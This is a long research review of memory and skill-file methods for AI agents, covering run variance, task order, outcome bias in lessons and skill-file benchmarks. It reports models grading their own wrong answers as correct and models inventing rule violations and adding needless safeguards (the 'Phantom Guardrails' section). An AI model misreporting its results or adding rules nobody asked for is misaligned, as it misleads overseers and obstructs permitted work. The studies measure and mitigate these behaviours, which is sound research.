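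The evidence for this increase is only moderate. Three runs give a poor estimate of spread, and both methods share a baseline, so the 24 cases aren't independent. In further tests of ReasoningBank, the spread increased in 7 of 12 cases with the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B and in 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The evidence is much clearer that scores vary a lot from run to run, with or without memory.

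### Why the gains shrank

Ye and colleagues suggest that lessons help less when the agent is already good at the tasks. *REM* (2026) reports an experiment that supports this, in which five coding models received the same memory. The three that solved at most 31% of problems unaided gained 1 to 4 points from a written summary of past experience. The two that solved more than 47% did worse with every kind of memory, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 47.5% to 39.4%. Most of these results come from one run per model, but a loss of eight points is unlikely to be only noise.

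A stronger agent can't fully explain why ReasoningBank helped less in the re-test, though. Ye and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models in the original paper. Without memory, it scored 49.0%, only slightly above the original 46.7%, but ReasoningBank added 2.0 points, compared with 7.2 in the original. The two studies used different agent software and different sets of tasks, and at least one of those differences probably matters.

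Hajimiri and colleagues tested whether the extra tokens used to retrieve and write lessons would be more useful elsewhere. They gave an agent without memory up to 15 steps per task instead of 10, and removed duplicated text from the web pages it read. With Gemini 3 Flash, this agent solved 44.8% of tasks, compared with 39.3% for each of the two memory methods, and used fewer tokens. It also had the best average with the other two models they tested.

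The extra steps explain only part of this. Based on the team's figures for each site, the plain agent would have averaged about 41.4% with the same 10 steps and no changes to the pages. That is still two points above ReasoningBank, although ReasoningBank ran on different software and with more randomness in its answers. On a set of office tasks, the two tied at 55.6%.

These benchmarks may not test memory well, since most of their tasks are self-contained. An agent that works on the same company's systems for months might benefit more from written lessons.

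Condensing past runs can also lose useful information. On SCUBA, a benchmark of customer-management software, Ye and colleagues' agent scored 33.2% when shown whole past runs, 31.1% with ReasoningBank and 29.7% without memory. *Memory Tax* (2026) found that condensed guidance could beat whole runs on web tasks, but that several condensing methods did worse on tasks involving software tools. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested whether altering the stored material changed agents' behaviour. Agents reliably depended on whole runs but often overlooked or misread condensed ones.

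Hajimiri and colleagues report that agents using Gemini mentioned at least one retrieved lesson in over 95% of tasks, and they take this as a sign that the lessons strongly influenced the agents. But ReasoningBank's prompt includes an instruction to discuss each lesson, so a mention doesn't show that the lesson changed what the agent did.

### The order of the tasks

The order of tasks can matter for an agent with memory, because it carries lessons from early tasks into later ones, but it shouldn't matter for an agent that starts afresh each time. Researchers usually run WebArena in the order of its task numbers, and Ye and colleagues found that this order tends to go from easy to hard. In two of the three examples they plot, the agent without memory passes about 75% of the first tasks but less than 40% of those numbered above 150. The benchmark's writers probably began with simple tasks.

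Starting with easy tasks could help a memory, just as a good set of starting examples helped Xiong's driving agent. The first lessons come mostly from successful runs, and the agent has them when the tasks get harder. In a shuffled order, some of the first lessons come from failures on hard tasks. Real users don't sort their requests by difficulty, so the shuffled results are probably a better guide to practical use.

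Some results don't fit this explanation. ReasoningBank did slightly better on VisualWebArena when the tasks were shuffled. *Evo-Memory* (2025) tested easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy task orders. Simpler memory methods performed very differently in the two, but a method that keeps revising its memory did well in both and reached its highest success rate, 94%, when the hard tasks came first. Researchers could test the explanation directly by measuring each WebArena task's difficulty with the plain agent, then comparing an easy-to-hard order, its reverse and several random orders.

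Task order can even determine which method looks best. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) compared three methods on the same five learning tasks in three different orders, keeping the settings and random seeds the same. Each method came first in one of the orders. *The Past Is Prologue* (2026) added a controller that accepts or rejects each proposed change to the memory. On a coding test, the controller raised the scores of two memory methods and made those scores vary less from one order to another.

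### Lessons that advised impossible actions

To find out why memory could make an agent worse, Ye and colleagues read some of the stored lessons. Many recommended using an API, a way for programs to exchange data with a website directly. The agent could only use a browser, but the model that wrote the lessons had not been given that information. Other lessons advised asking the user for confirmation, which is usually sensible, but this benchmark had no user to reply, so an agent that followed the advice could wait until its time ran out.

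Ambiguous tasks led to other bad lessons. One request mentioned teeth grinding and asked the agent to show something that could help. The intended solution was to find a mouth guard in the online shop, but the agent gave medical advice, failed, and wrote a lesson about asking for a patient's history before giving guidance. In another task, the agent correctly answered that a customer had spent "$0.00", but the benchmark's grader marked it wrong because the expected answer was "0". The agent then wrote a lesson about checking whether the customer had other accounts.

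The map lesson shown earlier came from a run that the benchmark marked as correct. The question was whether a driver could get from Pittsburgh's airport to a university in the city within an hour. Directions wouldn't load, so the agent estimated the time from the straight-line distance and answered yes, which was right. The estimate was good enough for a yes-or-no question, but the lesson recommends it as a general substitute for directions. The earlier such a lesson entered the memory, the more often the agent retrieved and used it. A filter that accepts only runs with correct results would have kept this one. (*Lessons from Luck* (2026), covered in the next section, asks what happens when the result itself is due to chance.)

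For the lesson-writing step, Ye and colleagues then gave the model the benchmark's grading criteria and a record of whether each click or text entry had worked, and told it not to recommend APIs, outside websites or requests for confirmation. With all three changes, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second, and stayed about the same in the usual order.

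The team says this recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. They seem to measure that loss from ReasoningBank's own score in the usual order. If the loss is measured from the score of the agent without memory, the recovery is about 44%, but the agent with lessons still scored two or three points below the one without memory. Even this partial recovery may be optimistic, because the team wrote the new instructions after seeing what had gone wrong on the same tasks, and people who use an agent rarely have grading criteria to give it.

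### Testing a lesson before storing it

A filter can test the lesson instead of judging the run. *Live-Evo* (2026) writes new lessons for the tasks the agent did worst on, then has the agent repeat each task with the new lesson in its prompt. It stores the lesson only if the score rises by more than a set amount.

This should catch advice that the agent can't follow, but useless lessons can still pass by chance. Ye and colleagues' plain agent solved 65.4% of WebArena tasks at least once in three runs, but only 43.3% every time. So even without any lesson, its result changed from run to run on about 22% of tasks. If the agent solves such a task half the time and has just failed it, a useless lesson has a 50% chance of seeming to fix it. Repeating the task several times, with and without the lesson, would reduce this risk.

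A lesson may also help with the task it came from but do harm elsewhere. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) argues that improvement on the original task is not a reliable reason to store a lesson, because many lessons that seem useful contain unsafe shortcuts or apply too broadly. The map lesson would probably pass *Live-Evo*'s test on the task that produced it. Testing it on other map tasks, including some that ask for an exact distance, would be more likely to expose the problem.

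### How many runs and orders a comparison needs

Ye and colleagues note that most papers on web agents report a single run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs. They ran coding agents in twelve configurations, ten times each, on the 500 bugs in SWE-Bench Verified. With the same agent and settings, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they removed the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words.

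Suppose a method's scores have a standard deviation of *σ* points from run to run, and the true difference between two methods is *d* points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

*n* = 15.7 *σ*²/*d*²

runs of each method. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical *σ* of 1.5. Detecting a difference of 5 points then takes 2 runs of each method, 2 points takes 9, and 1 point takes 36. A gain of 1.5 points, like ReasoningBank's in the re-test, would take 16. The p-values from the re-test suggest a slightly smaller *σ* of about 1.2, which would reduce this to about 10 or 11, still more than the six runs that Ye and colleagues completed.

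Repeating the same task order doesn't show how a method would do in another order. If scores vary between orders with a standard deviation of *τ*, then with *m* orders and *r* runs of each, the standard error of a method's average score is

√(*τ*²/*m* + *σ*²/(*mr*)).

If *τ* is 2 points and *σ* is 1.5, sixteen runs in one order give a standard error of 2.0 points, while sixteen runs that each use a different random order give 0.6 with no more computing power. ReasoningBank's two shuffled WebArena scores were only 0.9 points apart, so the true *τ* for random orders may be smaller than 2. But both scores were more than five points below its score in the usual order, so no number of runs in that order would have revealed the problem.

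To test a claimed gain of one or two points, researchers should run each method at least ten to twenty times, reshuffling the tasks before each run with memory. Ye and colleagues say one pass through WebArena with GPT-5-mini costs about $25 without memory, and they expect memory to add little. Sixteen runs with memory and sixteen without would cost around $800.

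## Lessons written after lucky and unlucky outcomes

Repeated runs can show whether a memory method works on average, but ReasoningBank writes each lesson from a single run, using different instructions for successes and failures. This can produce a bad lesson even if every run is correctly labeled a success or failure, because a sound decision sometimes fails through bad luck and a poor one sometimes succeeds.

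People also confuse the quality of a decision with its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a physician's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and add about five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The students knew the risks as well as the physician did, so the result was not evidence of how good the decision was. Seven of the eight students whom the researchers questioned afterwards said that outcomes shouldn't count, but as a group those seven still showed the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same bias in a study of 692 people.

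### An experiment with assigned luck

*Lessons from Luck*, an October 2026 experiment by Kazuki Nakayashiki, tests whether a similar bias gets into written lessons and changes what an agent does next. Nakayashiki published the plan and code before collecting the data. The experiment works like this:

1. There are 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two tools that cost the same. A log of past runs gives a success rate of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one.
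2. A script describes a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools. Nakayashiki assigns the outcome, either a success or a passing error such as a temporarily unavailable server.
3. A model reads this run and writes a lesson, following ReasoningBank's instructions with two small changes.
4. A fresh session of the same model gets the log, the result of the previous run and one note. It names the tool it would use first in the next run.

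The better tool's record is strong enough that one more failure would not change which tool is better. The note in step 4 is either the lesson from that run, the lesson from a run with the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare instruction to use the worse tool. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers, including answers for two alternative sets of writing instructions.

### Separating the lesson from the failure

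A model that has just read about a failure might switch tools without any lesson. To allow for this, the experiment uses a *difference-in-differences*. If *Y* is the share of answers that name the worse tool, the effect of the lesson is

(*Y*[failure, lesson] − *Y*[success, lesson]) − (*Y*[failure, irrelevant] − *Y*[success, irrelevant]).

The first bracket is the change in behaviour after a failure when the model has the lesson. The second is the same change when the model has an irrelevant note in the same format. Subtracting the second bracket removes the model's reaction to the failure itself and any effect of having a note to read.

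| Previous run | Worse tool named, with the lesson | Worse tool named, with an irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|
| Better tool succeeded | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Better tool failed | 11.6% | 0.4% |
| Worse tool succeeded | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| Worse tool failed | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For the better tool, the effect is (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points, with a 95% range of 9.7 to 12.6. The second bracket, which measures the difference with the irrelevant note, is small on average but larger for some models. With that note, Qwen 3.8 Max named the worse tool 0.8% of the time after a success and 4.3% after a failure, so leaving out the second bracket would overstate the effect for that model by 3.5 points.

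When the worse tool succeeded by luck, this had almost no effect (0.2 points). The log may have been enough to prevent a larger effect. The scripts also differ in that the agent gives a reason for choosing the better tool but not the worse one.

The lesson mattered only when paired with a report of failure. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had succeeded, they named the worse tool 0.2% of the time. The lesson also mentions the failure, so some of the effect may come from models reading about the failure twice. Nakayashiki proposes testing this with a note that records the failure but gives no advice.

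### Good advice in the wrong place

GPT-6.1 Sol and two of the Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, chose the better tool every time in all four of the formula's conditions. The effect was 35 points for Qwen 3.8 Max and 28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and these two models together account for about half of the average effect. Each model read only its own lessons, so the experiment can't show whether the affected models wrote worse lessons or used them less carefully.

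In one task, Qwen wrote a lesson saying to try the other backup tool "in the same run" if the first one fails. The advice is sensible, and a person reviewing the stored lessons might well have approved it. But in the next session, the model cited the lesson and started with the worse tool. The log showed 196 successes in 365 runs for that tool, against 309 for the better one.

*When Should Agents Remember?* reports that narrowing a harmful lesson's scope sometimes removes the harm and keeps the useful part. This lesson was already limited to a single run, so it might also need an instruction to start the next run with the usual tool.

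Checking whether lessons named the worse tool would have missed the problem in Grok 4.7. None of the lessons Grok wrote after a chance failure named that tool, yet Grok chose it 10.5% of the time after reading them. Of the lessons Opus wrote after a chance failure, 67% named the worse tool, but this did not affect its choices. Testing with planted instructions would also have suggested that Grok and Kimi K3 were safe, because they almost never obeyed the bare instruction to use the worse tool.

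### Whether reacting to a failure is a mistake

An outcome can be evidence about the odds when they are uncertain. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments involves two decks of cards. Everyone knows the ordinary deck has 26 red and 26 black cards, so drawing a red card and putting it back reveals nothing new about the deck. The mystery deck has an unknown mix, so drawing a red card is a reason to expect more red cards.

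In half of the 256 tasks, the log includes a statement that failures are independent one-off events, so switching to the worse tool is clearly a mistake. The lesson's effect in those tasks was 4.2 points. The other tasks don't specify whether failures are independent, so the better tool could plausibly still be broken. The effect there was 18.1 points.

Suppose the tools normally succeed 85% and 60% of the time, and a broken tool always fails. If *h* is the chance that the better tool is still broken, switching makes sense when

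0.85(1 − *h*) < 0.60,

or when *h* is above 29%. The prompt describes the log as stable for months and both tools as operational that day, so an estimate that high would be hard to justify. Still, most of the 11.2-point average comes from tasks where switching wasn't clearly wrong.

The lesson's influence is harder to defend than the switch itself. Models with an irrelevant note had the same facts about the tools and switched only 0.4% of the time overall. Since the two kinds of task are equally common, these models switched less than 1% of the time even when the log was inconclusive. The lesson added no new evidence, but the models knew only that their notes came from earlier runs and may have assumed that the lesson reflected wider experience.

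### Instructions that judge the decision

Asking how to prevent a failure, as ReasoningBank's failure instruction does, implies that the agent made a mistake. Nakayashiki tried two alternatives:

- *Judge the decision.* Three added sentences tell the model to consider whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew at the time, not to treat one outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound.
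- *Same instruction for both outcomes.* The model gets one neutral instruction after a success or a failure, and may answer that nothing needs to change.

Across all 11 models, the share naming the worse tool after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5% with the first change and 3.1% with the second. The table covers the six models with a clear effect.

| Model | Original instructions | Judge the decision | Same instruction |
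|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

Under the published plan, a change counted as reducing harm only if it lowered both the difference-in-differences and the simple gap between the lesson and the irrelevant note after a failure, and the 95% range for each reduction excluded zero. Both changes met this standard on average, but neither met it in all six models. Judging the decision met it for Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, and the same-instruction version met it for every model except Mistral. A developer would therefore need to test new wording on the model that will use it.

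Either change could also have a drawback that this experiment couldn't detect, because every failure in it was temporary. A model that has learned not to conclude much from one failure might not record that a tool has really broken. Measuring this would require tasks in which a tool's reliability changes.

### Fixes for failures that never happened

Another experiment supports the idea that instructions can make a model look for mistakes that aren't there. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed five models the records of a simple board game and asked them to choose safeguards for the agent that played it. Every move was legal, but one of the options was a safeguard against a violation that never occurred.

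The models chose this safeguard in none of 60 attempts when the records had no noticeable pattern, but in 15 of 60 when an agent happened to repeat a square. In those 15 attempts, the models often claimed that the repetition broke a rule. One model, GLM-5.1, made 11 of the 15.

Removing the description of the games as failures from the instructions stopped the false alarms, and so did adding one sentence to state that the list of rules was complete. Patterns that didn't resemble a familiar game rule never triggered false alarms.

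Neutral wording did not always keep the useless safeguard out when the process repeated. When models could add safeguards but never remove them, they added the useless one in 11 of 60 four-round sequences. ReasoningBank's memory also only grows, so a mistaken lesson would stay there too. Requiring a confirmed failure before accepting a safeguard kept the useless one out every time and still let in the safeguards that fixed real errors. The useless safeguard did no harm in the game, so this experiment provides evidence about false diagnoses but doesn't measure the harm they can cause.

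### Scores that agents give themselves

Bad luck can mislead an agent even when it is given the true result, and many agents also have to judge the result themselves. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* measured how often models judged their own wrong answers to factual questions to be correct. The rate was 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the grading differed too much to rank the models.

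In a test on database queries, an agent approved 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones. It got 32% of tasks wrong when it retrieved no wrong memories, and at that error rate about 28% of the approved memories would be wrong. But the agent made more errors when it retrieved wrong memories, and including that feedback raises the predicted share to 45%, close to the observed 42%.

A stronger judge did little to correct the scores. On the factual questions, the correlation between Haiku's scores and the truth was 0.22. This rose to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 lowered suspicious scores, and to 0.81 with a check that looked up outside evidence. GPT-5.4 tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku, and averaging three GPT judges didn't help.

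For database queries, the researchers lowered a memory's score if its query crashed, returned nothing when the question expected an answer, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. About 90% of the memories flagged this way were wrong. Accuracy on 1,534 questions was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with the agent's own scores and 56.9% with the corrected scores.

If lowering a wrong memory's score does *g* of good on average and lowering a good memory's score does *h* of harm, the correction helps whenever its precision is above *h*/(*g* + *h*). At 90% precision, it would help even if each mistake did almost nine times as much harm as each correct flag did good. The flags can be useful even if they miss many wrong memories.

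These checks make the record of what happened more accurate, but they can't correct for luck. An agent that knew its results perfectly would still record an unlucky run as a failure.

### Measuring what a lesson does

Writing the lesson from several attempts can reduce the role of luck. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent runs the same task several times in separate copies of the environment. A model reflects on each run separately, and the system writes the final memory from all the reflections. If a tool works 85% of the time and its failures are independent, all four attempts in a set of four will fail only about once in 2,000 sets. An outage that affects every copy would still mislead the agent.

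Another approach is to measure how lessons affect later tasks. *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write lessons into a playbook and read it before each task. One agent wrote three playbooks from the same tasks in different orders. It scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the playbooks, and 78.4 without one.

The agents' own ratings of their lessons were unreliable. One lesson was to always give an answer when finishing a task, although many tasks didn't need one. The model reviewing the runs marked this lesson as helpful 123 times and never as harmful, but it belonged to the group of lessons that lowered success the most.

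Pham and colleagues instead sort the lessons into eight groups and include each group at random in half of the practice runs. They estimate each group's effect by comparing success with and without it. They keep the groups that help, then use fresh practice runs to choose between these shorter playbooks, the full ones and no playbook. Average success was 66.9 with this method, compared with 55.5 with the full playbook and 54.1 with none.

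This works well for large effects, but the harm from one unlucky lesson may be too small to detect this way. For example, a better tool might succeed 85% of the time and a worse one 60%. The better tool fails in 15% of runs, and a model like Qwen then switches to the worse one about 35 points more often because of the lesson. Each switch lowers the chance of success by 25 points, so the average loss is 0.15 × 0.35 × 25, or about 1.3 points. With random inclusion, the standard error of an estimated effect is about 2*σ*/√*n*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of a single result and *n* is the number of practice runs. An 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point loss would require more than 20,000 runs.

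The real loss could be larger or smaller. Nakayashiki's models read one lesson once and never ran the tool they chose, and an agent that lacks the log or has collected many such lessons might do worse. Nakayashiki, the sole author, used language models for most of the work, including the design and analysis. A separate AI agent recalculated the main results and got the same numbers, but nobody has repeated the experiment with new data. The experiment's main advantage is that it creates the unlucky failure every time, so 256 tasks per model were enough to reveal an effect that ordinary testing would probably miss.

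## Skill files made from agent runs

A skill file sets out a procedure for a whole class of tasks, while a lesson usually comes from one run. The writer of a skill file can draw on many runs, so one unlucky result should matter less. But an error in the procedure can affect every task in the class.

### What a skill file contains

Anthropic introduced an open format for skill files that other companies have adopted. In this format, a skill file is a folder whose main document, SKILL.md, begins with a name and a short description, followed by the instructions. The folder may also hold scripts, templates and reference pages.

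*SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent finds and loads a skill file. When a session starts, the software that runs the agent puts only the names and descriptions of the installed files in the prompt. The model reads a file's instructions only if the description seems to fit the task, and it opens scripts and reference pages as it needs them. This keeps the prompt short, but the model may not read a good procedure if its description is vague.

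In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about 2 million published skill files, including any that appear in more than one source. Half of the main documents they downloaded were shorter than about 1,200 tokens, and 60% of the folders contained only the main document.

### Writing one file from many runs

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trace2Skill*, first released in March, write a skill file from hundreds of runs at once. For spreadsheet work, the method goes like this:

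1. An agent attempts 200 tasks with a starting skill file installed, and the benchmark's verifier labels each run a success or a failure.
2. Copies of the model work in parallel, and each reads one run and proposes an edit to the starting file. For a success, the copy looks for behaviour worth repeating. For a failure, it can open the spreadsheet, compare it with the correct answer and test a fix. If it can't establish why the run failed, it proposes nothing.
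3. The model merges up to 32 proposals into one, then merges the results until a single set of edits remains. Its instructions favour changes that recur across runs. A program rejects edits that conflict or break the format.
4. The agent attempts 200 other tasks with the finished file.

Steps 2 and 3 both filter. In one merge of 323 proposals, 55% supported recalculating formulas after writing them and reopening the file to check the results. Another 16% supported precautions such as deleting rows from the bottom up so the remaining row numbers stay correct. Rarer advice went into 13 reference pages. Favouring recurring changes protects reasonably well against one-off accidents but not against systematic errors, because a model that misreads every run of one kind will propose the same bad edit many times.

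The team tried starting from Anthropic's human-written spreadsheet skill file and from a draft that a Qwen model wrote from general knowledge. The table shows the share of the 200 unseen tasks that each of two agents solved, averaged over three runs. The larger model produced both revised files from its own runs.

| Skill file | Agent with 122 billion parameters | Agent with 35 billion |
|---|---|---|
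| None | 27.7% | 19.0% |
| Human-written | 48.3% | 9.7% |
| Human-written, revised from runs | 69.8% | 30.8% |
| Model-written draft | 26.2% | 20.2% |
| Draft, revised from runs | 40.2% | 35.7% |

The draft alone made almost no difference, so the improvement in the last row came from the runs. The human-written file halved the smaller agent's score. With the revised file, that agent scored 21 points higher than with the human-written file, but only 12 points higher than with no file.

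The sizes of these gains are uncertain. For the larger agent, the 21.5-point gain over the human-written file had a standard deviation of 9.5 points across the three runs. On a larger set of 2,529 spreadsheet tasks, the revised draft raised that agent's share of fully correct answers from 17.5% to only 21.0%, while the revised human-written file raised it from 17.0% to 29.5%.

Ni and colleagues also compared the method with ReasoningBank, using the same runs. The larger agent scored 56.0% when it retrieved separate lessons and 69.8% with a single merged file. In another test, they replaced the investigation of each failure with a single model call that saw only the log. The two methods gave clearly different causes or remedies in 18 of 33 cases. For one run whose output was already correct, the single call returned three false causes of failure, similar to the false diagnoses in *Phantom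 Guardrails*. The full investigation led to better average scores in three of four comparisons, but it requires access to the correct answers.

### Files written without any runs

SkillsBench measures how much skill files help. It has 87 tasks, each with a verifier and skill files that people wrote or selected. Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, these files raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three combinations, the researchers also had the model write its own files.

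| Agent | No file | Self-written files | Human-curated files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The human-curated files raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while the self-written ones lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The model wrote each self-written file from the task description and a look at the working folder, under instructions not to solve the task, and had no past runs to condense. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether agents can learn procedures from experience, though people often cite the drop as evidence that they can't.

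In the early 2026 version of the paper, the loss from self-written files was only 1.3 points. Since then, the models have changed, and the set-up now uses separate sessions for writing and solving. Either change could have made the loss larger.

The cause of the current loss is also unclear. The team examined a small number of runs in detail and found that ten of twelve with Codex or Gemini CLI never opened the self-written files, so bad advice in the files could not have affected those ten. The team chose runs with extreme differences, however, and agents may have opened the files more often in other runs. Even if all missing results counted as failures, they would explain only about 1 point of the loss for Codex and 3 for Gemini CLI. Claude Code wrote the files and solved the task in a single trial, and in one case the writing used up the time for the task.

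Some of the files that agents did open were wrong. One listed the coordinates in a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them, which made the calculated mass of the object wrong by a factor of a thousand. The team later changed the test to accept that interpretation too. The clearest success came from a file that was closer to an answer key than to a procedure. Its writer had worked in the same environment as the test, and the file listed every page element that the verifier would check.

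The gains from the human-curated files are probably larger than most users would see, because the team rejected tasks where skill files made no measurable difference and chose files from the top quarter by quality. Their rules ban the files from including expected outputs and numbers specific to one task, but Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, argue that some of the files come close to solution guides. For a task about finding flood days, three files together provide the data service to call, the address of the flood thresholds and code for counting the days.

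### Revising a file after an attempt

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillLearnBench*, come closer to testing condensing. They gave a model one example of each of 20 tasks, had it write skill files, and tested those files on 100 examples in all. In one method, the model writes the files in a single pass. In another, the agent attempts the task, reviews the run and revises its files. In a third, the agent can question a teacher model that has the human-written files, and in a fourth, it follows a structured writing guide.

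Averaged over six writing models, the agent's success rate was 30.4% with single-pass files and 31.1% with self-revised ones, so attempting the task added very little. It scored 10.2% without a file, about 27% with files from the other two methods, and 74.5% with human-written files. In a longer test with one writing model and one category of task, repeated self-revision improved results at first and then made them much worse, while advice from the teacher kept improving them over four rounds.

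These single-pass files helped, but similar ones in SkillsBench did harm. The choice of tasks may explain much of this difference, because Zhong and colleagues kept only tasks that an agent without a file failed at least half the time. A file can do little damage when the agent would have failed anyway. Their agent also used about 70% of the single-pass files.

Trace2Skill produced much larger gains than self-revision did. It used 200 runs instead of one, and it had the correct answers. Nobody has tested which of these two differences matters more.

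### What agents do with the procedure

In *Demystifying Agent Skills* (August 2026), Jiang, Huang and colleagues compared skill files with *workflows*, meaning cleaned-up records of past runs. For each task, they gave an agent five past runs of that task in one form or the other and had it attempt the task.

The study has 8,135 run records. A model described 240 of them in its own words, and the team used these descriptions to define twelve kinds of behaviour. A person checked the descriptions and the grouping. A model judge then labelled 528 sets of three runs, matched by task.

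| Main behaviour | No file | Workflow | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success guided by a skill file | 10.4% | 0.4% | 61.6% |
| Success guided by a workflow | 0.0% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Success without guidance | 48.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Faulty environment or set-up | 5.3% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong output format | 7.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Failure to keep a background service running | 2.7% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
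| Garbled commands or code | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| Wrong algorithm or logic | 8.3% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| Checking the work without running it | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Running out of time | 1.7% | 10.6% | 4.4% |
| Misapplying or ignoring guidance | 0.8% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Limit of ability or a safety restriction | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

The labels aren't perfect. The judge credited a skill file for 10.4% of the runs in which the team had supplied none.

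Agents succeeded in 61.9% of runs with a skill file, 55.9% with a workflow and 59.1% with neither. The 6-point advantage over workflows is probably real (95% range 0.8 to 11.4 points), but the 3-point advantage over no file could be due to chance. According to the judge, the files helped mainly by giving the agent a sequence of steps and checks, and supplied missing knowledge in only 4.5% of cases. They nearly eliminated set-up failures but did little to prevent wrong algorithms.

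Workflows keep the detours and failed attempts of the original runs, which Jiang and colleagues think is why agents with workflows ran out of time more often. This is plausible, though on tasks with complete records those agents used about 18% fewer tokens than agents with skill files. Brevity alone isn't enough, since on 26 tasks agents succeeded 47.7% of the time with a short plan based only on the task description, compared with 79.2% with a skill file.

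The choice of runs mattered much more than one would guess from the averages. Skill files written from five successful runs beat no file for both agents on all three benchmarks, by 11 to 29 points. Files written from five failed runs did worse than no file in all six comparisons, by 2 to 11 points. The writer also needed to know which runs had succeeded. With three successes and two failures, one agent scored 74.6% when the writer had these labels and 40.0% when it didn't, compared with 50.0% without a file.

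Failed runs can still be useful if the writer can investigate them. In Trace2Skill, a file revised using failed runs alone raised the larger agent's score to 65.8%. Jiang and colleagues also tested each file on the task its runs came from. A file written from successes could therefore contain much of the solution, and the gains they report may not carry over to new tasks.

### Finding the file among many

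An agent usually has to choose among many skill files. Jiang and colleagues put the right files for each SkillsBench task in pools of 5 to 100 files. As the pools grew, the share of opened files that were right fell from 29.6% to 3.3%, but the average success rate rose slightly, from 36.4% to 39.3%. With 100 files, agents still opened most of the right ones.

The researchers conclude that opening the right file is neither sufficient nor necessary for success. Another possibility is that the files contributed little even in the smallest pools. Gemini CLI solved 36% to 39% of tasks in this experiment. With the same model, Li and colleagues report 36.0% without a file and 60.8% with only the right ones. The two experiments differ in other ways, but a no-file condition on the same tasks would have shown how much the files helped.

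In April 2026, Liu and colleagues tested agents on 84 SkillsBench tasks under increasingly realistic conditions, using a collection of 34,198 public skill files.

| Files available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right files, with an instruction to load them | 55.4% | 38.5% | 41.2% |
| Right files, agent decides | 51.2% | 38.9% | 31.6% |
| Agent searches the collection plus the right files | 40.1% | 33.5% | 26.7% |
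| Agent searches the collection alone | 38.4% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| None | 35.4% | 21.8% | 20.5% |

Claude lost 11 of the 16 points it had gained from skill files when it had to search for them. The best search method put about two-thirds of the right files among its top five results, and Claude often ignored files it had found. Even without a search, adding irrelevant files to the right ones reduced its score from 51.2% to 43.5%.

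When the collection didn't include the purpose-written files, Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower than they did with no files. The researchers take this as evidence that irrelevant files mislead weaker models, but a difference of one or two points on 84 tasks could easily be due to chance.

Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the agent attempted the task first and then rewrote the skill files it had found. This didn't help when the collection lacked the right files. The method also gives the agent an extra attempt, so a fair comparison would give the agent without files two attempts as well.

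SkillBuffBench, from November 2026, is designed to measure this loss more carefully, but the paper has no results. Dong and colleagues plan to run 11 models in four kinds of agent software, with no skill file, with files a person has chosen, and with an installed library that the agent has to search. They will also switch the agent's memory on and off, because stored notes could supply the same procedure as a skill file. The benchmark has only four tasks so far, so it could show differences between agents on those tasks but would give a poor estimate of the average loss.

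### Deciding whether to admit a skill file

A developer should first test whether the agent does better with the new file than with no file. Comparing the revised spreadsheet file only with an older one would have made it look much better for the smaller agent than it was. The developer should also test every model that will load the file, because the same human-written file helped one Qwen model and hurt another.

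The test tasks should be ones the writer has not seen, and the agent should run each several times. Suppose a file's true effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of *b*, and the result on a single task varies between runs with a variance of *w*. With *n* tasks and *r* runs of each, both with and without the file, the standard error of the average gain is

√[ (*b*² + 2*w*/*r*) / *n* ].

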